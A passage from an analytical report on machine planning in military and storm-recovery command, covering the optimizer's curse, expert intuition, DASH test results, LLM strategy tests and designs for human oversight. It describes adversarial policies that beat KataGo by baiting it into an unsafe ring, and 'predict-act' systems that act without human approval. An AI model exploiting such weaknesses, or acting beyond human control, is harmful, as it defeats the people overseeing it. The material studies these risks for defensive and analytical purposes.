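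The model assumes all the plans are independent draws from the same distribution. This probably underrates short lists, since an experienced staff's first three plans are likely to be much better than three random ones. Software may also produce 90 variations on five ideas, in which case the best of them is closer to the best of five, which is 1.16. The model gives every plan the same r regardless of how many there are, but a staff with an hour can spend 20 minutes on each of three plans and only 40 seconds on each of 90. The model also counts only the average result, so a plan with a good average can rank highly despite a small chance of disaster.

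The values of r are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real campaigns or storms. If software could judge all 90 plans at r = 0.6, the gain would be 1.48, about twice what the careful staff achieves with three. But an opponent may deliberately lower r. Clark, Patt and Walton warn that an enemy could use feints to teach an unsupervised planner that bad plans work.

### The optimizer's curse

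A long list of options also makes the winning plan look better than it is. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who always pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average. Estimates contain errors, and the top option often ranks first partly because its error was favourable.

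In a simple example of the optimizer's curse, several options have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. With three options, the highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations of the error too high, and with ten it is 1.54 too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces these results.

The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ, because the best one is then more likely to have the highest estimate. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, a decision-maker picks the best one 73 percent of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22 in this case, then corrected it to 0.54 (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Errors shared by all the estimates cause less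 disappointment than independent ones. If every repair plan relies on the same weather forecast, a mistake in the forecast raises or lowers all the estimates together, so it does little to change which plan ranks highest.

The curse can be severe for a long list of poorly judged plans. Suppose each plan's estimate in the model above is noisy but right on average. With 90 plans and r = 0.3, the winning estimate would be about 8.2 standard deviations above the average plan, while the plan's true value would be 0.74. With three plans and r = 0.9, the estimate would be 0.94 and the true value 0.76. The two lists lead to plans of almost the same quality, but a commander who believed the estimate of 8.2 might keep no reserves. The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that choosing the plan with the highest estimate may well be the best decision available, and that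 the mistake is to expect too much from it.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates by combining each one with the value expected before the analysis. In the model, this multiplies each estimate's distance from the average by r squared, which turns 8.2 into 0.74. The ranking stays the same if all the estimates are equally reliable. Otherwise, an unfamiliar plan with a high but unreliable estimate may fall below a familiar one.

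Ben-Haim objects that planners often do not know the probabilities this correction needs. One alternative he discusses is to set a minimum acceptable result and choose the plan that can withstand the largest errors and still reach it. Suppose a storm manager has to reconnect at least 80,000 homes. Plan A should reconnect 95,000, but estimates of this kind are typically wrong by 20,000. Plan B should reconnect 90,000, with a typical error of 5,000. Plan B is better by this standard, despite its lower estimate, because it can withstand an error twice the typical size, while plan A can withstand only three-quarters of its typical error.

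### Experts who consider one plan

Some people decide well without comparing plans. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues studied how fire company commanders make decisions. They expected the commanders to compare at most two options, but *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually thought of only one.

A commander recognised the situation as similar to ones they had met over more than a decade, and this suggested a course of action. They imagined carrying it out, modified it if they found a flaw, and moved on to the next most plausible option if the flaw had no easy fix. Klein called this recognition-primed decision. Researchers later also found it in military command and in the management of offshore oil installations. It is a form of satisficing, but experience puts a good option first, so in terms of the model,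 an expert's first plan is not a random draw.

Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab tested a similar idea in *Take The First* (2003). They showed handball players video scenes from a game, paused each one, and asked what the player with the ball should do. The participants gave the first option that came to mind, listed others, and then picked the one they thought was best. The early options tended to be better than the later ones, and participants who generated fewer options made better and more consistent decisions.

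Handball has fixed rules, however, and players learn at once whether a pass worked. The research on fire commanders is also limited because studies of this kind usually identify experts by their reputation among colleagues. Klein's team did not test whether the same commanders would have done better by comparing several plans.

Daniel Kahneman came to the subject from research on the errors of experts. In the 1950s Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by people, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study. Lewis Goldberg later asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests, and built a formula to imitate each clinician. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because people, unlike formulas, judge the same case differently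 on different occasions. Kahneman had once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but results from the training school showed the assessments were almost useless.

Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must have regularities stable enough to learn, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Uncertain environments such as poker and war can meet the first condition, because good moves reliably improve the chances of success without guaranteeing it. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether their intuition is right.

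A new or rarely exercised system of systems often fails both conditions. A fire commander attends many fires and soon sees whether a plan is working, but someone may coordinate the recovery from a regional blackout, or a new coalition's campaign, only once in a career. The participants and their equipment will have changed since the last event, so what worked then may not work now. Results can take weeks to appear, and then it is hard to tell which decision caused them. Parts of the system may still meet the conditions. A foreman who has repaired hundreds of lines probably has good intuitions about how long a repair will take, even if nobody has them about the whole recovery.

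Human planners are weaker than usual in such cases, but a machine planner that learned from past operations has the same problem as they do, because its data describe a system that no longer exists. A planner that works from a model of the system avoids this only if the model is right. So r may be low for people and machines alike when a long list of options looks most attractive.

### Choice overload

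Psychologists have also asked whether long lists harm decisions directly. In an experiment from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting stall in a grocery shop. Of the people who stopped there, 30 percent bought a jam when the stall offered six, but only 3 percent did when it offered 24.

The results of later experiments varied widely. Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (2010) and found that having more options had an average effect close to zero, helping in some experiments and hurting in others. Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman found in *Choice Overload* (2015), a meta-analysis of 99 observations, that overload was more likely when the options were complex, when the task was difficult (because of time pressure, for instance) and when people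 were unsure what they wanted.

A staff that has to compare complicated plans in a crisis meets at least the first two of these conditions. But most of the experiments used consumer products and measured outcomes such as satisfaction and whether people bought anything. A commander has to choose something, and the quality of the plan is what matters. The meta-analyses therefore give little reason to think that a long list is harmful in itself. A more likely danger is that people judge each plan less carefully when there are more of them.

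### When does speed help?

Deciding quickly can matter more than deciding well when delay does a lot of harm. Suppose 40,000 homes have no power, and the first workable repair plan would reconnect them after ten hours on average. That is 400,000 home-hours without electricity. A plan that is 10 percent better would save 40,000 home-hours, but if the crews stand idle while the staff looks for it, an hour of searching cancels that saving. Delay is even worse in a fire, because the fire grows while people deliberate.

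Waiting can also provide information. In the earlier example of the two districts, suppose that the storm's path becomes certain in two hours, and that crews who wait can still reconnect 9,000 homes. Waiting is then better than sending them north at once, unless the forecast already gives the north more than an 83 percent chance.

Faster planning lets a staff wait longer before deciding. If it cuts its planning time from six hours to ten minutes, it can start shortly before the deadline instead of six hours ahead, and use what it learns in between. Clark, Patt and Walton similarly argue that quicker assessment of plans would let commanders put off choices that narrow their later options.

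Military writing on decision-making often treats speed as an advantage over the opponent. Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) note in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* that this tradition links success to going through the decision cycle faster and more skilfully than the adversary. The tradition goes back to John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who devised the OODA loop with fighter pilots in mind.

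Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, argues that the idea of outpacing the enemy's decision cycle does not transfer well from a duel between two pilots to a large organisation. False information can enter each of the organisation's many decision cycles, and acting on it faster makes its effects worse. Talk of outpacing the enemy can also lead commanders to assume that the enemy thinks as they do. Daniels adds that the best moment to act depends on what the opponent is doing, so a force that moves as soon as it can may move too early. He also cites a RAND wargame in which the speed of machine decisions led to quicker escalation.

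Some of these objections apply more to the popular version of the OODA loop than to Boyd's own. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that Boyd stressed adaptability as well as speed. An article from CSIS, an American think tank, says that people overlook the "orient" stage, which involves interpreting the situation, and that Boyd never intended the loop as a complete theory of how to win at the strategic level. But Daniels is surely right that a faster cycle does little to help someone who has misunderstood the situation.

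Fast planning also doesn't shorten the rest of the cycle. If a storm room's cycle takes four hours and planning takes 30 minutes of that, even instant planning would save only an eighth of the time. One way to save more time is to decide in advance. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes systems that act automatically once their confidence in a prediction passes a threshold preset by people. This removes the human delay at the moment of action, but the system then acts on the prediction even if it is wrong.

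### The conditions for a gain

Extra options are most useful when software can screen out bad plans before people study the rest. In the model, suppose software judges 90 plans at r = 0.3 and passes its top three to a staff that judges plans at r = 0.9. If the software and the staff make unrelated errors, the expected gain is about 1.4, compared with 0.76 when the staff judges three random plans. So even a poor judge can be useful for screening. The gain is smaller if both rely on the same faulty data, or if the software's plans are so unfamiliar that the staff can't judge them well. A staff whose first ideas are very good also gains less from screening.

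Faster planning helps when delay does harm and the crews or units can act on the plan at once. It also helps when the staff uses the time saved to gather information or check the plan. Quick action is safest when people can reverse it. A storm manager can send a crew to an obvious fault immediately and redirect it later if better information arrives, so a hasty decision wastes perhaps an hour of driving. A commander cannot undo a strike on the wrong target, so has much more reason to use the extra time for checking.

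## At which planning tasks do machines outperform people?

Machines beat people most clearly at tasks with fixed rules and an agreed score. The evidence gets weaker as tasks become more open-ended, because it is harder to say what counts as a good plan, and because many tests compare machines with each other or with people who have little experience of the task.

### Games

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, four games to one. In 2017 Libratus beat four professionals at two-player poker. By 2019 programs were playing the strategy video games StarCraft II and Dota 2 at a professional level. In 2020 another program won every round of a simulated dogfight against an experienced fighter pilot, although the simulator gave it exact information about the other aircraft, which a real pilot would not have.

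Scharre (2023), in *AI's Inhuman Advantage*, draws a lesson for command and control from the video games. Both sides had the same units and information, so any advantage had to come from how they processed that information, made decisions and acted. The programs followed the whole map at once, made few careless mistakes and coordinated several units precisely, even when programmers limited them to human reaction speeds.

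Diplomacy is closer to a system of systems, because its seven players negotiate alliances that any of them can break. Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game. Cicero played well, but these results don't show that it was better than the best human players.

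Some of these programs coped badly with small changes. The Dota 2 program won 99.4 percent of more than 7,000 games against the public, but whenever the game's publisher added characters or items, the developers had to modify the program by hand, which they called "surgery". In one match the audience chose a poor set of characters for the program, and Scharre reports that it kept using its usual tactics even though they did not suit those characters.

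Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues later found a more serious weakness in Go programs, described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although human amateurs can beat it. The program gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the program's own groups, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur player, learned the method and repeatedly beat KataGo without a computer's help.

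In a 2024 follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tom Tseng and colleagues tried three defences, including training KataGo on examples of the attack. Some stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents beat every defended version, mostly with variations of that attack.

A planner can be superhuman on average and still very weak in the worst case. Suppose a planner makes a disastrous choice in one of every 1,000 situations. Storms arise independently of the planner's weaknesses, so during storm repair it fails 0.1 percent of the time, or about once every ten days if it makes 100 decisions a day. An enemy who discovers the situation that causes the failure, and can bring it about, can make the planner fail every time. Average results are therefore a better guide to how a planner will perform in storm repair than in a military campaign.

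The Go researchers could play against an exact copy of KataGo as often as they liked, and an enemy would usually lack that access. Their attacking program won far less often against Go programs it had not trained against. So keeping a planner secret probably gives some protection, but an enemy who steals a copy or sees enough of its decisions might still find a weakness.

### Grids, airspace and supply chains

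Machine planners do well at storm repair, as the crew-scheduling results showed, and at another civil task, keeping a power grid running from minute to minute. When a high-voltage line is close to overload, operators can sometimes relieve it by changing the connections inside a substation to reroute the power. The number of possible configurations is enormous, and a bad one can overload other lines and start a blackout.

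RTE, the French transmission operator, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which contestants submit software that has to keep a simulated grid running while demand changes and lines fail. Many used reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. In *Managing Power Grids Through Topology Actions* (2023), Malte Lehna and colleagues compared one such agent with a program that follows rules written by people. After the researchers improved both, the two programs performed about equally well, but the learned agent needed much less computing time.

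In 2025 Enrico Marchesini, Benjamin Donnot and colleagues published RL2Grid, a harder set of tests that they designed with grid operators. Standard reinforcement learning methods struggled with the tests' long time horizons and physical limits, and the researchers concluded that real grids would need new methods. Studies in this field usually compare programs with each other rather than with human operators, so they don't establish whether any of the programs is superhuman.

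Air traffic control has a clearer human standard. Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the main British air traffic control company. It has built a simulation of real airspace in which AI agents give instructions to aircraft, and qualified controllers can assess the agents on the competencies they expect of people. An agent that passed would meet the standard for a competent controller, but might not outperform one.

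It would be difficult to show that an agent is safer than air traffic controllers, because controllers so rarely let aircraft get too close. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent makes a dangerous error less than once in a million instructions, testers would need about three million instructions without such an error. It would be easier to show that an agent handles more aircraft at once or saves fuel.

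Researchers can compare machines directly with people in the beer game, the supply-chain exercise in which John Sterman's players did badly. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, Carol Long, David Simchi-Levi and colleagues reported that teams of language-model agents cut costs by up to 67 percent compared with teams of students. The saving depended on the model, the spending limits and the information given to the agents.

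However, outperforming human teams is a low standard. With the simple ordering rule in Sterman's study, costs were about 90 percent lower than with his human teams. The two studies are not strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that a company choosing a planner should compare it with a good formula as well as with people.

An earlier study of the beer game is more relevant to systems whose parts have different owners. In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (2022), Afshin Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues trained an agent to fill one of the four positions. The standard formula for that position is to order enough each week to bring stock back to a fixed level, which works very well if everyone in the chain does it. When the other three players ordered as people tend to, the agent did much better than the formula. A planner that can adapt to other people's mistakes is useful in a supply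 chain because no company can make the others order sensibly.

### Generating military courses of action

Military planning is more open-ended than these tasks, but software can search for plans in much the same way once someone has described the situation in numbers. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for placing a battalion's platoons before a battle. With 16 different platoons and 14 possible locations, there are about two billion billion arrangements.

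The method starts with 256 arrangements spread evenly over the possibilities and simulates a battle for each. It then makes new arrangements by moving a single platoon in a good arrangement or by combining two good ones. A new arrangement replaces the worst of the 256 if it is better. For ten platoons, the method needs to simulate only about 4,500 of the roughly 289 billion possible arrangements. It also groups together plans that are similar and have similar results, so that a commander sees a few distinct choices instead of thousands of variations.

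These plans perform well in a simulation that leaves out terrain and weather and has the enemy follow fixed routes however the battle develops. A real enemy would react, so the method's best plan could be poor if it depends on the enemy staying on the same road. Most automated planners need similar assumptions, so tests with outside judges, such as the US Air Force's DASH experiments, are more informative.

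In July 2025, DASH-2 tested only one task, matching weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one military team took part, and their developers watched crews do the task unaided before building the software. The software was far faster than the people and about as accurate.

Published figures for the machines' speed advantage range from 16 to 400 times, depending on the measure. The highest, from Breaking Defense, is for plans per minute, while the time to get an answer fell only by a factor of 120. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund as saying that the machines made recommendations "16-fold faster", though he may have been averaging over more tools or tasks.

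In the DASH-2 case where 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, a single adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. At least two-thirds of the errors therefore had the same cause. Mistakes like this are easy to fix once someone notices them, but until then a commander who rejects one bad plan may find the same flaw in the next.

In DASH-3, held that September, American, Canadian and British operators and seven teams of developers worked out whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Experts judged 97 percent of the best tool's plans viable, against 48 percent of the people's. The tool took less than a minute, compared with about 19 minutes for the people.

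One likely reason is memory. Breaking Defense reports that the people often forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing under pressure, while the best software kept all of it. The working-memory research would predict this, and it also suggests that people would do better with problems and equipment they know well, since they would have less to keep in mind.

The weak human baseline, the prepared data and the handling of weather all limit what the 97 percent result shows. Some of the bad plans in DASH-2 ignored the weather, but organisers added weather to DASH-3 only by hand, so the result doesn't show that developers had fixed this kind of error.

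The Air Force also ran the test, wanted the tools and published the results. Its announcement gives a viability score for the best tool but not the others. It omits how many plans the experts judged, so 97 percent could mean 32 plans out of 33 or 970 out of 1,000. The gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss easily, but an independent test with experienced planning staffs would be much stronger evidence.

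A plan can be viable, respecting every limit on fuel, time and equipment, and still need work before anyone would want to carry it out. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator who began as a sceptic, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said they were a good starting point, which is compatible with the 97 percent viability figure. War on the Rocks argues that incomplete intelligence in a real operation could lead to elegant but flawed plans, and that only an experienced planner might spot the flaws.

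The Air Force has since tried to connect the tools. In May 2026 it held a larger experiment, called MASH, to test whether different companies' software could work together on a series of decisions. Connecting the tools is necessary because generating courses of action is only one of the 13 steps in the Air Force's planning framework, and a high score on one step doesn't guarantee a good final plan. If every step were 97 percent reliable and the errors were independent, only about 67 percent of plans would get through all 13 without an error, though people or software could catch some of the errors along the way.

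Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis of MASH was still under way, but that early trends showed "a significant acceleration in decision-making speed". Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, with a Space Force member leading a mixed crew. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools run in the same test environment. The organisers presented the July experiment mainly as a success for cooperation between the services and for faster procurement. DASH-3 remains the most informative of these experiments on the quality of machine plans.

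### Tests of strategic judgement

Two studies from 2026 tested language models on business strategy, which is even more open-ended. Strategists must commit resources before knowing what will happen, and may wait years to learn whether the decision was right.

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* tested how well 19 models could predict which American technology projects would raise more money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. The 30 projects were still raising money in autumn 2025, so nobody yet knew the results, and all had launched after the models' training data ended. Each model read anonymous summaries of about 500 words and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. It compared every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers turned its 870 answers into a ranking.

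For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 346 managers online, had each judge three pairs of projects, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training also ranked all 30 projects on paper while the researchers watched by video.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% |
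| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers' joint ranking | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Random guessing would give a correlation of zero and get half the pairs right. The best model's lead over the managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and three investors are too few to show much about how well the best professionals could do.

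Luck may also explain part of the best model's score, since it was the highest of 19 models tested on 30 projects (the optimizer's curse). But luck can't explain the whole result, because most of the GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71. The results may be biased because a GPT-5 model wrote the summaries, possibly making them easier for similar models to use. Teams that combined people and models did no better than the best model alone.

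*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) tested decisions instead of predictions by having 34 models play Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery company for eight simulated years. An established technology brings in about 80 percent of the revenue at first but will decline, while a new one needs several years of investment before it pays off. Each year the player sets prices, forecasts sales and divides a research budget that is too small to fund everything. Large forecasting errors or repeated losses get the player fired.

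Many models had probably read about this simulation in training. Four of the six could explain how to win it when asked. The researchers therefore changed the names of the company, its products and customers, and rewrote the background briefing. After that, none of the six could give useful advice from the new name alone.

The comparison group was 249 MBA students on their first attempt. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue from both technologies and final-year revenue from the new one. Early models such as GPT-3.5 scored far below the student average. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 scored above it, and o3-mini scored highest. But newer and generally more capable models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below the student average.

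The newer models made high profits from the old technology and neglected the new one. GPT-5's stated plan, for example, was to pause all research on the new technology because of long lead times. The pattern was similar in an easier version where players could not be fired, so the firing rules were not the main cause.

These models may have been bad strategists, or they may have pursued a different goal from the one the researchers scored. The instructions called for strategic decisions but did not explain the scoring, and a player who cares mainly about profit has some reason to protect the old business. Allen and McDonald tried telling the models to focus on the new technology. The newer models improved slightly but still did worse than the best older ones had with the original instructions. The older models then spent too much on the new technology and got fired sooner.

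This suggests the problem was partly one of judgement, but the result isn't conclusive because the new instructions replaced an unclear goal with a narrow one. A fairer test would tell the models all three parts of the score. The same difficulty would arise in a storm room. If a manager asks a planner to restore power quickly, it may reconnect as many homes as possible tonight and put off replacing a damaged transformer, which will take weeks. The manager might have wanted that work to start at once.

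Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best forecaster in the Kickstarter study but did worse than the average student at running the battery company. GPT-5 models also forecast well but ran the company badly. A model's skill at predicting which plan will succeed therefore seems to be a poor guide to how well it makes a series of decisions with delayed effects. A command staff should test a machine planner on the task it will actually do, and test it again when the model changes, since a newer model may be worse. The results for these 2025 models may not apply to the more capable models released since.

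### Johnson's argument about novel situations

The political scientist James Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) that AI cannot reliably support, let alone replace, human judgement about strategy. He starts from the "orient" stage of John Boyd's OODA loop, which draws on experience, culture and an understanding of the wider political situation. Johnson says observations mean little without this stage.

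In his account, machine learning finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. This works for routine tasks such as logistics, satellite navigation and sorting intelligence reports, but works badly when data are scarce, poor or deliberately falsified. Nuclear crises are an extreme example, because there have been so few that a system would have to learn from invented ones. War also keeps changing, because each side reacts to the other and tries to break any rules.

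Johnson argues that people can cope with this because they look for the best explanation of surprising facts and can examine their own thinking. He admits that their rules of thumb often mislead them, but thinks these rules still give people a better chance than machines in an unfamiliar situation. He also doubts that armed forces can solve the problem by limiting AI to tactical decisions, because these can have strategic effects.

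Recent results weaken the claim that machines need data on closely similar cases. The best machines did better than the people they were compared with even though the Kickstarter projects were new, the battery company had unfamiliar names, and neither the people nor the software had seen the DASH-3 problems before. Language models learn from such a wide range of text that they can often make sensible judgements about cases they have never seen.

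People also seem to plan less well than the comparison assumes. Johnson has in mind commanders with what Clausewitz called genius, but ordinary staffs make most decisions. The operators in DASH-3 struggled with unfamiliar problems, and about 90 percent of the participants in simulations like Dietrich Dörner's eventually failed. People may be able to revise their whole view of a situation, but they often fail to do so under pressure.

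But much of the argument still holds, because these tests posed new cases of familiar kinds of problem. The DASH-3 briefing included the commander's intent and the chance that each weapon would work against each target. The people who wrote it had already decided what was going on and which facts mattered, so they had done most of the orientation. The Kickstarter study likewise gave the models the question to answer. None of these tests required software to notice that everyone had misunderstood the situation.

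The tests also give little evidence of how the machines would perform against an enemy who adapts. Nobody in the Kickstarter study was trying to deceive the models, and the simulated enemy in the Swedish planner could not change its route. Johnson wrote that weaknesses such as vulnerability to manipulation are structural, not bugs that developers can easily patch, and the attempts so far to defend KataGo support his view. Go is also an unusually easy setting for building a defence, since its rules never change and both players see the whole board.

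Nuclear crises remain hard for both machines and people, because no test can show how well either would predict the behaviour of governments that have almost never been in one. This lack of data is a reason not to be confident in anyone's predictions, but it doesn't by itself show that a human commander would predict better than a machine.

Johnson also asks which national interests are worth soldiers' lives, and when a government should seek peace instead of escalating. These are questions about values, which better predictions would not answer. A machine planner could estimate how many people would die under each course of action, but someone would still have to decide how many deaths the objective is worth.

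## How would people and machines divide the decisions?

Designs for human-AI teams nearly always let people set the goals. They differ in who generates the plans, who chooses between them, and who can stop a plan once units have started carrying it out. The final choice can matter less than it seems, because someone who picks one of three plans has no say over the thousands the software has already rejected.

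### Supervisory control and levels of automation

In the 1960s, William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan studied how someone on Earth might operate a mechanical arm on the Moon. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to get there and back, so an operator who steered the arm directly would always be reacting to an old picture. Ferrell and Sheridan proposed what they called supervisory control, in which the operator sets short-term goals and a computer on the Moon carries them out. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, watches what it does, intervenes if something goes wrong and learns from the result.

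Supervisory control lets one person manage many machines, or very distant ones. Lisanne Bainbridge raised the main objection in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Once a computer does the routine work, the supervisor loses the practice needed to take over in an emergency. People are also bad at watching for rare faults, because even a highly motivated person can't pay proper attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour.

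In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each of these to a different degree. For selecting an action, the scale has ten levels:

- 1: the computer gives no help
- 2 to 4: it offers all the options, a few of them, or only one
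- 5: it carries out its suggestion if the person approves
- 6: it carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time
- 7 to 9: it acts on its own, and informs the person always, only when asked, or only when it decides to
- 10: it acts on its own and ignores the person

A storm manager is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and effectively out of it from level 7. Parasuraman and his colleagues accepted a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information, but recommended less in selecting actions when a mistake could do serious harm. These functions are hard to separate in practice. If the software's damage map leaves out a flooded substation, a manager who makes every decision personally will still base those decisions on incomplete information.

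### Human command, machine control

Mosaic warfare, the idea of assembling forces on demand from many small units, comes from DARPA, the US military's research agency. For example, a frigate and several unmanned vessels might replace three destroyers. In their 2020 study for CSBA, Clark, Patt and Schramm proposed directing these units through a division of labour they call "human command, machine control". DARPA sponsored the study, and Patt had been deputy director of the DARPA office that announced mosaic warfare, so the study is not an independent assessment.

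The process has six steps:

1. The commander enters the tasks into a computer, along with an estimate of the enemy's strength. In the study's wargames, the orders also gave each task's priority, timing, location and acceptable risk.
2. The software finds the units it can contact, and the commander chooses which of them it may use.
3. The software queries these units, and each one replies with its position, capabilities and condition. Clark and his colleagues compare this to a ride-hailing app.
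4. The software simulates combinations of units and proposes one or more courses of action.
5. The commander and staff check the proposals against the wider strategy. They choose one, or change the tasks and run the software again.
6. Staff officers send out the orders, although the software might eventually do this itself. The units coordinate with each other and report back when they finish, when they find they can't, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about.

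Armed forces usually decide who should command whom, then try to build a communications network to match. Clark and his colleagues reverse this, so that commanders direct whichever forces they can reach. If jamming splits a force, the software divides it into cells, each with its own commander and copy of the planner. Tasks that depend on each other stay within one cell. The cells share data when they can, and otherwise use their own sensors and a model to predict what the others are doing.

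US forces already expect junior commanders to use their initiative when they lose contact with their superiors. These commanders have no planning staff, so Clark and his colleagues want the planner to do that work. But if two cells wrongly predict each other's actions, they could carry out conflicting plans and not find out until contact returns. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a CSIS study supported by the Pentagon's AI office, Jensen puts more weight on officers who can check the software's recommendations and take control if the networks fail. Armed forces could use the planner and still have such officers, but only if the officers regularly practise without it.

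The main argument for this design is that software can examine combinations that no staff would think of. Some of these may have a lower estimated chance of success than a standard plan but work better in practice because the enemy doesn't expect them. The main objection is that commanders may approve these unfamiliar plans without being able to judge them, since players in the study's wargames readily accepted such plans. Clark and his colleagues want the software to explain its proposals, for instance with a diagram of the units' movements and communications. This would help a commander understand a plan, but it wouldn't show why the software proposed that plan over the others. Clark and his colleagues also admit that the design's benefits are "largely theoretical" so far.

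*COA-GPT* (2024), by Vinicius Goecks and Nicholas Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory, presents a more interactive planner. The commander describes the mission in words and images, and a language model drafts courses of action within seconds. The commander then says in ordinary language what should change, and the model revises the draft. Goecks and Waytowich tested the planner on a scenario in a military version of the video game StarCraft II. The commander can object to one part of a plan without restating the task or working out which instruction produced that part. However, someone who keeps correcting a draft may never consider a fundamentally different plan.

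### Building human choices into the software

Elise Annett and James Giordano, of the US National Defense University, think that a final human approval comes too late. By the time software requests permission to strike a target, it may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets, leaving the person few real alternatives. Requiring approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes the software attractive. In *Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, they propose building the commander's intent into the software beforehand, as limits on what it may do and weights for different aims. They call this synthesized command and control. In a storm room, the software might have a rule never to energise a line before its crew confirms that everyone is clear, and might give the hospital the same weight as 5,000 homes.

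Annett and Giordano describe the idea using terms from signal processing. They treat the software's behaviour as a spectrum, A(f), in which low frequencies represent things that should change slowly, such as policy and the commander's intent, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local conditions. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the low frequencies and strengthens or weakens the high ones depending on the circumstances. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives the system's actual behaviour, S(f).

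This is a helpful picture of their goal, but engineers couldn't build a system from it. Annett and Giordano don't explain how to measure the frequency of a decision such as sending a crew north, or how to derive W(f) from a commander's orders. They also use S(f) in two ways, for the system's behaviour in the text and for "supervisory constraints" in the figure caption.

The more basic objection is that nobody writing the limits can foresee every situation. The weights are also value judgements. Someone has to decide that a hospital counts as much as 5,000 homes, and that person could be an engineer at a software company rather than the storm manager. Annett and Giordano accept that command responsibility would then have to cover the design of the system as well as individual decisions.

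In *Losing the Loop*, an essay from April 2026, the same two researchers keep people more directly involved (Annett and Giordano, 2026). They list five levels of autonomy, from software that only assists to software that directs itself. As autonomy rises, human judgement moves from the moment of action to design and policy. They argue that the danger comes less from autonomy itself than from people watching passively, so they would require human approval at set points of escalation and a record of each decision for later review.

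By August, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) had gone further in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2*. They would let software observe, interpret and carry out orders within limits that people set, but leave the decision entirely to people. They consider it unacceptable to give up accountability for the use of force in exchange for speed. This version seems safer, but it brings back the problem that Annett and Giordano raised in their opinion article, because the person would again be deciding from software's interpretation of the situation.

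### Acting on a preset threshold

In another pattern, which Sam White of the US Army War College calls "predict-act", software acts without human approval when its confidence in a prediction passes a preset threshold. White (2026) thinks armed forces are drifting into this pattern, often without noticing, as they automate the OODA loop stage by stage. First they merge observing and orienting into automatic recognition, then add forecasts of the enemy's next move, and finally drop the deciding stage because it has become the slowest.

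The argument for predict-act is that some threats arrive faster than a person can respond. Some air defence systems already fire automatically for this reason. White's chief objection is that predict-act systems act on predictions that don't explain why something will happen. An enemy could deceive them with false signals, and models trained on past events may miss new kinds of events. If both sides had such systems, one side's system could act on a wrong prediction and trigger a response from the other side before either government knew there was a crisis.

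White compares automatic recognition to the intuition of the fire commanders Gary Klein studied. But the commanders also mentally tested a plan before acting, and an automatic trigger skips that step.

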